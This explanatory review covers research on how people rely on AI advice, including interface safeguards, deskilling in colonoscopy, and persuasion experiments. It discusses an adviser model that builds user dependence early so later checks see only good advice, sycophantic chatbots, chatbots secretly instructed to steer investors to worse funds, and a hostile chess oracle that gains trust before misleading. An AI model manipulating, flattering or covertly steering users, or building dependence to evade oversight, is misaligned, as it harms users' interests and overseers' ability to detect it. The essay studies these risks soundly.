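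Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. The average ratings only partly support this. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but chance could explain both differences.

People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more from forcing, mainly on the harder task of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both right rose with forcing from 2% to 11%. Among people who enjoy thinking less, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second.

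None of the three designs did significantly better than the others, but they have different practical drawbacks. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 recommendations adds 50 minutes. Deciding before seeing the recommendation means doing the task without help, which is reasonable for a radiologist who can read a scan in seconds. But the purchasing manager would have had to research suppliers alone before opening the report, so the agent would have saved no time.

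### Forcing people to examine a plan

For longer tasks, an interface can make people question the AI's approach instead of asking them to do the work first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. GPT-4o supplied a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

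One group answered short quizzes about the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback for the AI, and this feedback showed whether they had noticed the mistake.

People who examined assumptions missed significantly fewer mistakes than people who did the what-if exercise. But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the results don't show that either exercise is better than none.

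A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result less clear. Ghosh and colleagues report that the odds of giving accurate feedback were about half as high in the assumptions group as in the group without an exercise. They also report that people did better on the tasks with mistakes, although the raw figures show that they did worse. One possible explanation is that the researchers coded accurate and inaccurate feedback the wrong way round.

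The exercises did not significantly increase the effort people reported for the whole task. People rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although they did not catch significantly more mistakes that way than with no exercise. In separate interviews, half of the 12 participants preferred the assumptions quiz, and one said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process".

Like the radiologists' ratings, these opinions are a poor guide to what works. A firm that asks its staff which design helps them most could easily choose one that doesn't help them catch more mistakes.

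### Warnings

A warning takes almost no effort to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments based on an invented disease. In the first, 175 students looked at images of cells and used the more common of two colours to decide whether a patient was ill. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of the first 60 images. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same mix of colours.

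Before starting, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The students who received no figure made more and more errors on the images that the AI got wrong. By the second half of the AI-assisted phase, they were making significantly more of these errors than the students who had read that 20% were wrong.

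Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error than the AI's accuracy. Comparing the two wordings does not establish this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The "80% correct" group also did not differ significantly from the group given no figure, so it is unclear how much the wording matters.

Students who received no figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate. They had noticed roughly how often it failed and still followed it. People also can't tell from an overall error rate which recommendations are wrong. These students could check by looking at the colours, so a warning that made them look could help. It would help less if someone had no quick way to check.

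A second experiment found that a general message about possible errors and biases in AI also made people less likely to adopt the AI's mistake. In the third experiment, people who received the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors on the images the AI got wrong than people who classified them without AI.

The first experiment's main measure, errors on images that the AI got wrong, cannot show whether warnings also made people reject correct advice. Experiments by Kim and Song, cited by Vicente and Matute, give some reason to suspect that they do. People accepted an AI's recommendations less often after learning either that it had a 20% error rate or that it had 80% accuracy. If any mention of accuracy lowers acceptance, part of the warnings' effect may be a general loss of trust.

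### Confidence signals

Readers can use a signal that varies from one answer to the next to decide which answers to check. Examples include the AI's own confidence and the results of tests and scanners that programmers run on AI-written code. In a second trial, published in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues showed 72 physicians the model's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a traffic-light rating of each answer, derived from three other models. A sufficiently accurate rating of each answer can single out a bad recommendation, but a benchmark score is the same for every case, so on its own it can only raise or lower trust overall.

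Bansal and colleagues' review task shows how informative a good confidence signal can be. They first corrected the AI's confidence figures, which were a poor guide to how often it was right, and then split each set of 50 reviews at the median confidence. The AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews where it was less confident and on 1 of the other 25.

But people do not necessarily make good use of such information. When the AI was less confident, one version of the interface also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. After doubting the AI, they still had to work out the right answer themselves. In the meal experiment, one of the groups that saw the advice immediately was also shown the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. This group did no better than the one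 that saw only the explanation.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone. Everyone who had the AI's help saw the confidence figure, so the experiment cannot show whether it improved accuracy beyond the recommendation alone.

### When the signal is wrong

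A green light on wrong advice could be worse than no light, because it gives people a reason not to check. Suppose people follow 80% of wrong recommendations when there is no signal. With a traffic light, they follow 90% of those marked green and 40% of those marked red. If the light marks a share h of the wrong recommendations red, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow is

w = 0.4 × h + 0.9 × (1 − h)

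These figures are invented, but they show how strongly the result depends on h. If the light catches 80% of the mistakes, people follow 50% of the wrong advice. If it catches 20%, they follow 80%, the same as without a light. If it catches fewer than that, they follow more wrong advice than they would without one. Even a good light makes people more likely to follow the mistakes it marks green.

A light can also mark correct advice red. If it does this to a tenth of the correct recommendations, then at these rates people would follow 85% of the correct advice. That would be a loss if they followed more than 85% without the light.

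Ratings from other models are most likely to fail when the models share a weakness. If all three missed the wrong company name on supplier B's certificate, their agreement would be little evidence that the report is right. A check against a separate source, such as a register of certified companies, would be less likely to miss the error.

No experiment described here deliberately gave people a false confidence signal about otherwise identical advice. The closest is Li and Aral's, in which a helpfulness label raised trust in AI summaries even though the percentage it showed was random. This result suggests that people respond to a signal without knowing whether it means anything.

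### The measures compared

The table compares each measure with the alternative in the same experiment. The experiments used different tasks and people, so percentages in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Measure | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Rose from 78% to 83% | Rose from 67% to 78% | About 6 seconds per question |
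| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | Fell from 78% to 68% | Rose from 67% to 73% | About 21 seconds per question |
| Route drawn on a large maze (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Fell | Not reported separately, but overall accuracy rose | Requires an explanation that exposes mistakes |
| Step-by-step reasoning instead of a diagnosis alone (Spitzer and colleagues) | Little change | Rose somewhat | Three times as much text |
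| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Fell from 64% to 48% | Fell from about 72% to 67% (estimate) | More complex to use, with a 30-second wait in one design |
| Quiz about a plan's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | An extra exercise for each plan |
| "20% wrong" warning (Vicente and Matute) | Fell in the second half of the AI-assisted phase | Not part of the main measure | One sentence to read |

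Among ways to help people tell a language model's right advice from its wrong advice, good sources have the strongest support, because people who saw them followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often. A drawn route helped in a similar way on large mazes, where it made mistakes much easier to see. Cognitive forcing also seems to help people tell right advice from wrong, but it leads them to reject some right advice. Ordinary explanations mostly raise trust in whatever the AI says. No study covered here shows that warnings or overall accuracy figures do more than lower trust, though a warning may prompt people to check when checking is easy.

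The improvements are modest. In the formula for harm, e × w × (1 − s), lowering w from 64% to 48% reduces harm by a quarter, and lowering it from 78% to 68% reduces harm by about an eighth. Only the route that turned blue brought w to zero, in a test with 15 people, and it worked because the software already had information about where the AI had gone wrong. A designer with that information could usually correct the advice before anyone saw it.

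## Does reliance on an adviser grow with use?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, but an employee may consult the same adviser every day for years. Over that time, the share of wrong advice that the employee follows (w in the formula for harm) could rise if good experiences lead them to check less, or fall if they learn what the adviser tends to get wrong.

In a model published in August 2026, Oberman explores what happens if an adviser's own messages increase people's reliance on it. The model is mathematical and contains no data about people, so it can show what would follow from its assumptions but not whether they hold.

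### A rule for how reliance changes

In the model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round, the adviser sends a message, and ε is the chance that the person does what it directs. Oberman adds a rule for how ε changes from one round to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the latest message builds new reliance. A message that flatters the person, or encourages them to come back for every decision, would have a high η. The rule multiplies η by (1 − ε) because someone who already follows most advice can't become much more reliant.

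Suppose a person currently follows the adviser 20% of the time (ε = 0.2), 1% of reliance fades each round (δ = 0.01), and η is 0.05. Next round, ε will be 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or about 24%. If every message is like this one, ε levels off at η ÷ (η + δ), or about 83%. If reliance never fades, ε approaches 100%.

### Why an adviser might build dependence

Suppose training rewards the adviser for its users' approval. Oberman assumes that approval depends on how useful the message is, plus a bonus of α × ε, because people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher. Each round, the adviser can give the most useful answer, which leaves reliance unchanged, or a slightly less useful message that builds dependence. The second option lowers approval by c now but raises it slightly in every later round, so it increases total approval only if enough rounds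 follow.

In Oberman's worked example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, reliance does not fade, and the person starts at ε = 0. The discount factor is 0.95, meaning that approval counts for 5% less with each round of delay. A dependence-building message in the first round therefore costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in each later round. In a session of n rounds, the discounted gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

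This comes to 0.097 with 15 rounds, just less than the cost, and 0.102 with 16, just more. The best policy therefore builds dependence in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15.

The extra round changes the incentive but hardly changes the person. In a 16-round session, only one dependence-building message pays for itself, and it raises ε to 1%. Much more influence builds up in longer relationships, as the model's formulas show for the same values:

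| Length of the relationship | Dependence-building messages | ε afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 50 rounds | 27 | 24% |
| No end | 64 | 47% |

The adviser sends all these messages at the start, when there is the most time left to benefit from them, and gives useful answers after that. Someone who examined the relationship later would see only good advice. A more patient adviser would keep sending them for longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no end to the relationship, ε would reach about 90%.

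The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If 5% of reliance faded each round, building dependence would never be worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.95, however long the relationship lasted. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real assistant, so the example gives no reason to think that 15 messages is a safe length for a conversation.

### What a check, a cap and a reset can limit

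A developer might test an adviser once, before release, and find that people rarely follow it and that no single message can change their behaviour much. Oberman proves that such a test guarantees little. A message can only affect the share of behaviour that currently follows advice, so every message automatically stays within a limit set at the current ε. But ε can rise, and the adviser still passes the test at every step.

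A *cap* keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. A firm might approximate one by requiring staff to make a certain share of decisions without the adviser. The cap limits how much control a person can lose from then on, but the guarantee is weak when early decisions affect many later ones. At a discount factor of 0.95, a cap of 2% guarantees that the person keeps at least 60% of what they could have achieved alone, and a cap of 5% or more guarantees nothing. The adviser also still has a reason to build dependence up to the cap.

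A *reset* returns ε to a low starting level after a set number of rounds. If the sessions are short enough, the adviser has no time to benefit from the user's dependence, so the incentive to build it disappears. Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but deleting an assistant's memory does not delete its user's habits. A user who begins each session already inclined to follow the advice is still easy to influence, and the model can represent this with a high starting level after a reset.

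None of these measures reverses what has already happened. Suppose a person is in a good position but could take one irreversible step into a bad one, and the adviser recommends that step every round. Even with ε capped at 5%, the chance that they take it within 50 rounds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A reset wouldn't undo the step, just as it wouldn't cancel the signed contract in the supplier story.

Oberman counts a loss of control as a loss even if the adviser never abuses it. He measures control by what a person could still secure if the adviser did its worst. An adviser that only recommends what the person would have done anyway causes no harm, but as ε rises the person becomes less able to resist if its advice changes. In the model, the good outcome counts in the adviser's favor, but the person's loss of the guarantee still counts as a loss. Readers who care only about outcomes will worry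 less about this loss than those who think that depending on somebody's goodwill is itself a kind of unfreedom.

### Where the model may fail

People can learn from advice as well as obey or ignore it. Someone who understands why supplier A is safer may choose better next time without asking. Oberman leaves this learning out of the model and acknowledges that including it could only raise what a person can guarantee, so the model may overstate the loss. But learning from advice also lets the adviser influence people through their own reasoning.

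The model also represents reliance as a single number, but a purchasing manager might trust an agent's price comparisons and still check every certificate. No message can lower ε directly, because η is never negative. In the model, a blatant mistake would therefore leave the person as reliant as before, apart from the usual fading. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, however, people who learned after every puzzle whether they had been right followed wrong advice less often.

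The worked example also differs from its motivating story, in which Oberman's driver comes to depend on an assistant because its directions are usually right. In the example, only messages slightly worse than the useful answers build reliance. If good advice builds reliance by itself, as the driver's story suggests, ε could grow without any incentive to manipulate, and removing the incentive would not stop it.

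An adviser could follow Oberman's policy only if its training rewarded approval over a whole relationship and it learned that dependence increases that reward. Nobody has shown that a current model gives up usefulness now to gain influence later. However, there is some evidence on whether people approve of the conversations in which they defer most.

### Deference in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort what users believe, value or do. A conversation had the potential to distort actions if the user handed Claude decisions that depended on the user's own values, for example by asking what to write to a partner and sending the reply word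 for word.

Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential to distort actions was less common. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. People who use an adviser at work may therefore defer in this way less often than people who ask about their private lives.

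About one conversation in 5,500 showed signs that someone had acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Some people came back to say that a message they had sent "wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret following advice won't return to tell the assistant.

Sharma and colleagues tracked change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the most affected subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase.

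This apparent growth in reliance may have other explanations. The researchers could not follow the same people from one conversation to the next. New users may have been more inclined to defer from the start, or people may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Better models may also have led to fewer complaints about simple failures, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of those rated. The rise began around the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

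Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for distortion. This fits Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, although the ratings cannot show what people would have thought of a different reply. Approval was also above average when people had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on advice against their own values, often with regret. Ratings given before people see the results of advice may therefore reward bad advice.

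Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, generated up to 32 replies to each, and let the preference model choose. Giving it more replies to choose from did not much change the share of disempowering ones it chose. This result is mildly reassuring about one preference model, but the test compared single replies and could not detect an incentive whose benefits appear only over a long relationship.

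### Growing trust and fading skill

A person may follow more advice over time because they trust the adviser more or because they have become less able to do the task alone. The purchasing manager might stop opening certificates because the last fifty were fine. Or, after years of reading only the agent's summaries, the manager might no longer know what a valid certificate should contain.

In Oberman's terms, growing trust raises ε, while fading skill changes T₀, what the person would do without the advice. The model keeps T₀ fixed, and Oberman notes that neither a cap nor a reset would prevent T₀ from getting worse. Discovering a mistake may be enough to reduce trust, but a lost skill has to be practised again. Losing a skill can be harmless, as in Sharma and colleagues' example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. The loss matters for the human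 step if people need the skill to notice bad advice.

To measure growing trust, researchers would have to give the same people occasional wrong advice over months and see whether they follow it more often as time passes. None of the studies described here did this. The longer studies mostly measured how well people did without the AI, which is evidence about skill or effort.

### A month of checking the news

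In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through the MIT Media Lab's online sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

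The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The decline came almost entirely from fake items, which people increasingly took to be real.

Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points over the month. That fall could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 15.3-point fall to a small gain. Rani and colleagues suggest that people became dependent or tired within a session and partly recovered before the next one. If so, the larger decline is poor evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

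The study had no group that did the same task for a month without AI. Boredom alone might have made people less careful by the third session, especially near its end. Still, a month of discussing news with an accurate chatbot did not make people noticeably better at judging news on their own.

Phrases of agreement with the chatbot, such as "you're right", rose from 20.9% to 28.5% by the study's measure. This increase is the study's closest evidence of growing trust. But the researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants were mostly agreeing with correct advice. When participants' first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. The study cannot show whether they would also have followed more wrong advice by the end.

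Participants' own accounts varied. The researchers classed 18 of them as growing more confident in the AI and feeling it was teaching them, and 14 as becoming dependent on it. These categories are loose, since the paper quotes the same person's words as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry says that assistants that "tell" people the answer are more likely to foster reliance than those that "ask" guiding questions, which are better at helping people learn. In the study, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did better on new fake items afterwards (correlation 0.29) but slightly worse while using the chatbot. Danry describes this as a trade-off between speed and effort.

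The idea is plausible, but whether the chatbot asked or told varied from one conversation to another and was not assigned by the researchers, so people who were already better at spotting fakes may have drawn more questions from it. The researchers also examined 21 conversational strategies, so a few correlations of this size could arise by chance. Not every question seemed to help, since people whose chatbot asked how confident they were did markedly worse afterwards (a correlation of −0.42).

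### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days.

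The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Sánchez, reviewing research on AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

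Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the detection rate. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

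The examinations with AI give a further reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. If the software helps, as most trials suggest, the rate should have risen unless something else had changed or the doctors' own ability to find adenomas had fallen by more than the software could make up for. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination hardly changed.

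Even if AI did cause the fall, it may have reduced doctors' effort rather than their skill, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less focused and less motivated when the software was off. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

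| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, and the inexperienced doctors' extra practice, about 17 months between the first and last phases, could have hidden one. The software also gave the experienced doctors no measurable help, so they may never have come to depend on it. A three-year study by Okumura and others likewise found that detection without AI had not declined. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but ordinary practice could again have offset a loss.

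Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The news study fits this explanation, since people did worst straight after using the chatbot. Neither colonoscopy study covers doctors who learn with AI from the beginning. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 examinations before the trial, so they had some skill of their own to fall back on.

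## Can an adviser steer people towards someone else's ends?

The more people depend on an adviser, the more it matters whose interests the advice serves. When an adviser is steered to serve someone else, its errors add up over many decisions instead of mostly offsetting one another, as an honest adviser's do. Suppose an agent tells a machine maker how many rubber seals to order, 100 times a year. If each figure is 50 seals too high or too low at random, the year's total will typically be off by about 500 seals (50 × √100). If the supplier has arranged for every figure to be 50 too high, the firm buys 5,000 seals it doesn't need.

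Random mistakes in an adviser's reports don't keep favouring the same company, and some look odd enough to attract attention. They can still cost money, because a mistake in June that benefits a different supplier doesn't recover what was lost by choosing the wrong one in March. An adviser steering towards supplier B can emphasise delivery times when B is fast and price when B is cheap. Each report is defensible on its own, so the slant shows only across many of them.

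The person receiving advice often sees too little of it to notice steering. Suppose three suppliers are equally good, but the agent recommends supplier B half the time instead of a third of the time. A manager who reads ten reports will see B recommended in about five, and an honest agent would recommend B at least that often by chance about one time in five. An auditor who reads 100 reports will see B recommended in about 50, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand.

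### Two funds that track the same index

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested steered advice on a choice with a right answer. In their online experiment, 2,300 people played investors. In each of six periods, each person received 100 units of play money, worth 25p, and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

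Before any change in the index, a payment of x units is worth this much after fees:

Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97

Fund A is better for payments of up to 66 units and fund B for 67 or more, whatever the index does. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund.

Other investors could question a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which had all the fees and the investor's chosen amount. When the researchers simply asked this model for the better fund, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, it had hidden instructions to steer investors subtly towards a randomly chosen fund. The researchers presented it to some investors as a neutral adviser and to others as their bank's adviser. The second group knew that a participant representing the bank could earn a bonus depending on their choice. The remaining groups had human advisers instead of the chatbot, who earned a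 £2.50 commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot presented as neutral | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person on commission | 80% | 49% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82% | 38% |

When the "neutral" chatbot promoted the worse fund, 66% of investors followed it, somewhat fewer than the 80% who adopted a chatbot's honest-looking mistakes in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Compared with no advice, the chatbot caused about 29 extra mistakes per 100 investors. This took very little conversation, as the chatbot's instructions limited each reply to three short sentences and investors most often sent only one message.

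Steering also worked on people who did well alone. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when the "neutral" chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that some of them may simply have picked the lower percentage fee, which is the correct choice for large payments. If so, they had no sound reason for their choice to weigh against the chatbot's argument.

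Choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested all 100 units about 2% of the final value, or 6p on average, so people had little reason to be careful. If everyone in the high-investing group had invested the full amount, the harmful advice would have raised their average loss from about 0.3% to 1.1% of the fund, and the helpful advice would have cut it to 0.1%. Real fees add up, however, and an extra annual charge of half a percentage point takes about 14% of a lump sum over 30 years.

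The experiment included only 200 professional advisers, and they were not significantly less effective than the chatbots at promoting the worse fund. Conflicted advice is an old problem, and the experiment gives more reason to worry about a chatbot's instructions than about any special power of AI. The same chatbot helped people considerably when its instructions matched their interests.

### When the adviser agrees with the user

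An adviser can also agree with whatever its user already thinks. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, and it could serve a developer's interests if flattered users come back more often. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how it affects choices. They gave each of 1,510 American adults ten tasks from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes.

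The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leaning on average. The gap between people who had started on opposite sides was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than it was without AI, a reduction of about a fifth. On tasks with a right answer, chatbot users' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

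This is probably because the other 38% of considerations included points people had overlooked. A more flattering version of the chatbot, instructed to help users feel confident in their leaning, raised supporting considerations 77% of the time. With this version, the gap was about as wide as without any AI. Errors also tended to fall less than with the ordinary chatbot, though the difference was not always significant, and people's certainty rose more.

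Moving away from a first impression isn't always an improvement, and in tasks such as sharing money, nobody can say which choice was better. The averages could also hide harm on particular subjects. The ordinary chatbot seemed to push people apart in only one task, deciding how much to pay for coffee, and one such result in 30 could easily be chance.

The two experiments are compatible. A mildly one-sided adviser can still inform people if it mentions points against their view, but the fund chatbot had instructions never to depart from its assigned choice.

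### Changing opinions and changing actions

Political experiments show how far chatbots can shift people's views when told to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted ratings by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original shift remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

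*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive and professional persuaders. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what their partner told them was false.

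These shifts mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, usually after ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

AI's persuasive advantage also depends on what it is compared with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement.

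A changed rating is weak evidence of influence on the world, because moving a slider takes almost no effort and commits people to nothing. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

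The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though 15 is too few to rule out a moderate correlation. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It added 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An adviser can therefore get people to act without changing their opinions, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this effect.

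Signing a petition is still a small act, and the researchers paid people to have these conversations. AI also raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. When the effect of a conversation fades, it stops influencing people's later decisions, but that doesn't return money they have already given or cancel a contract they have signed.

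### An adviser that tries to make the player lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying the extreme case, in which an adviser far more capable than its user is working against them. A chess player receives suggestions from an oracle much stronger than either player. A random draw decides whether the oracle is friendly or trying to make the player lose, and the player knows the odds but not the result.

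The odds that the adviser is hostile must be set carefully, because following an adviser that is probably hostile can make sense for someone with no better information. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which, guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so a player should follow the adviser even if there is only a 15% chance that it is friendly. The proposal for the chess game makes hostility likely enough that always ignoring the oracle beats always obeying it, so the player can gain from the oracle only by judging individual suggestions.

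A hostile oracle cannot just recommend terrible moves, because the player would stop listening. It has to suggest moves that look good but fail several turns later, which requires understanding how people see the board. If it offers strong moves to earn trust, the player may reach a position good enough to win unaided. A friendly oracle can also struggle to be believed, because the best move can look strange, and a hostile oracle could offer the same reassurances about a bad one.

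Volunteers later tried a variant in at least two informal online games, with people as advisers and a chess program as the opponent. In each game, one honest and two dishonest advisers argued in a group chat over which moves a weaker player should make. The player in the first game won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. The dishonest advisers had spent much of the game suggesting good moves to gain trust.

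The second player, a beginner who was further below the advisers in skill, lost. Short of time, the beginner made a disastrous capture that a dishonest adviser recommended and the honest one called a blunder. By the end, though, the beginner was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture was lying, and identified the other liar after learning that there were two. Spotting a liar is evidently a different skill from avoiding bad advice, but two games are too few to tell how often people manage either.

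Chess players can also be too reluctant to take advice. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament players to evaluate positions, then let them revise their answers after seeing those of a stronger or weaker player. Weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation instead of following good advice, though the same habit would protect them from a hostile adviser.

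### What limits steering

The fund experiment gives little reason to rely on disclosure, the simplest protection, because knowing about the bank's bonus made no significant difference. Investors knew that the bank had an interest but not which fund it favoured, so they could not tell which way to correct. More specific disclosure may not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which chatbots led people to choose sponsored products, and explicitly labelling the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

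General distrust of AI advice is a poor safeguard. The German research group TRR 318 reports an experiment in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice the researchers made steadily worse. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

People can learn from results if those results reveal how good the advice was. In the fund experiment, the index rose by 30% or fell by 10% in each period, which would hide a 2% loss to fees. An investor in the worse fund could easily do well and credit the adviser. Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm should not recommend a product when an equivalent one always leaves the client better off, unless the firm records a reason specific to that client. This check doesn't depend on the investor noticing the loss.

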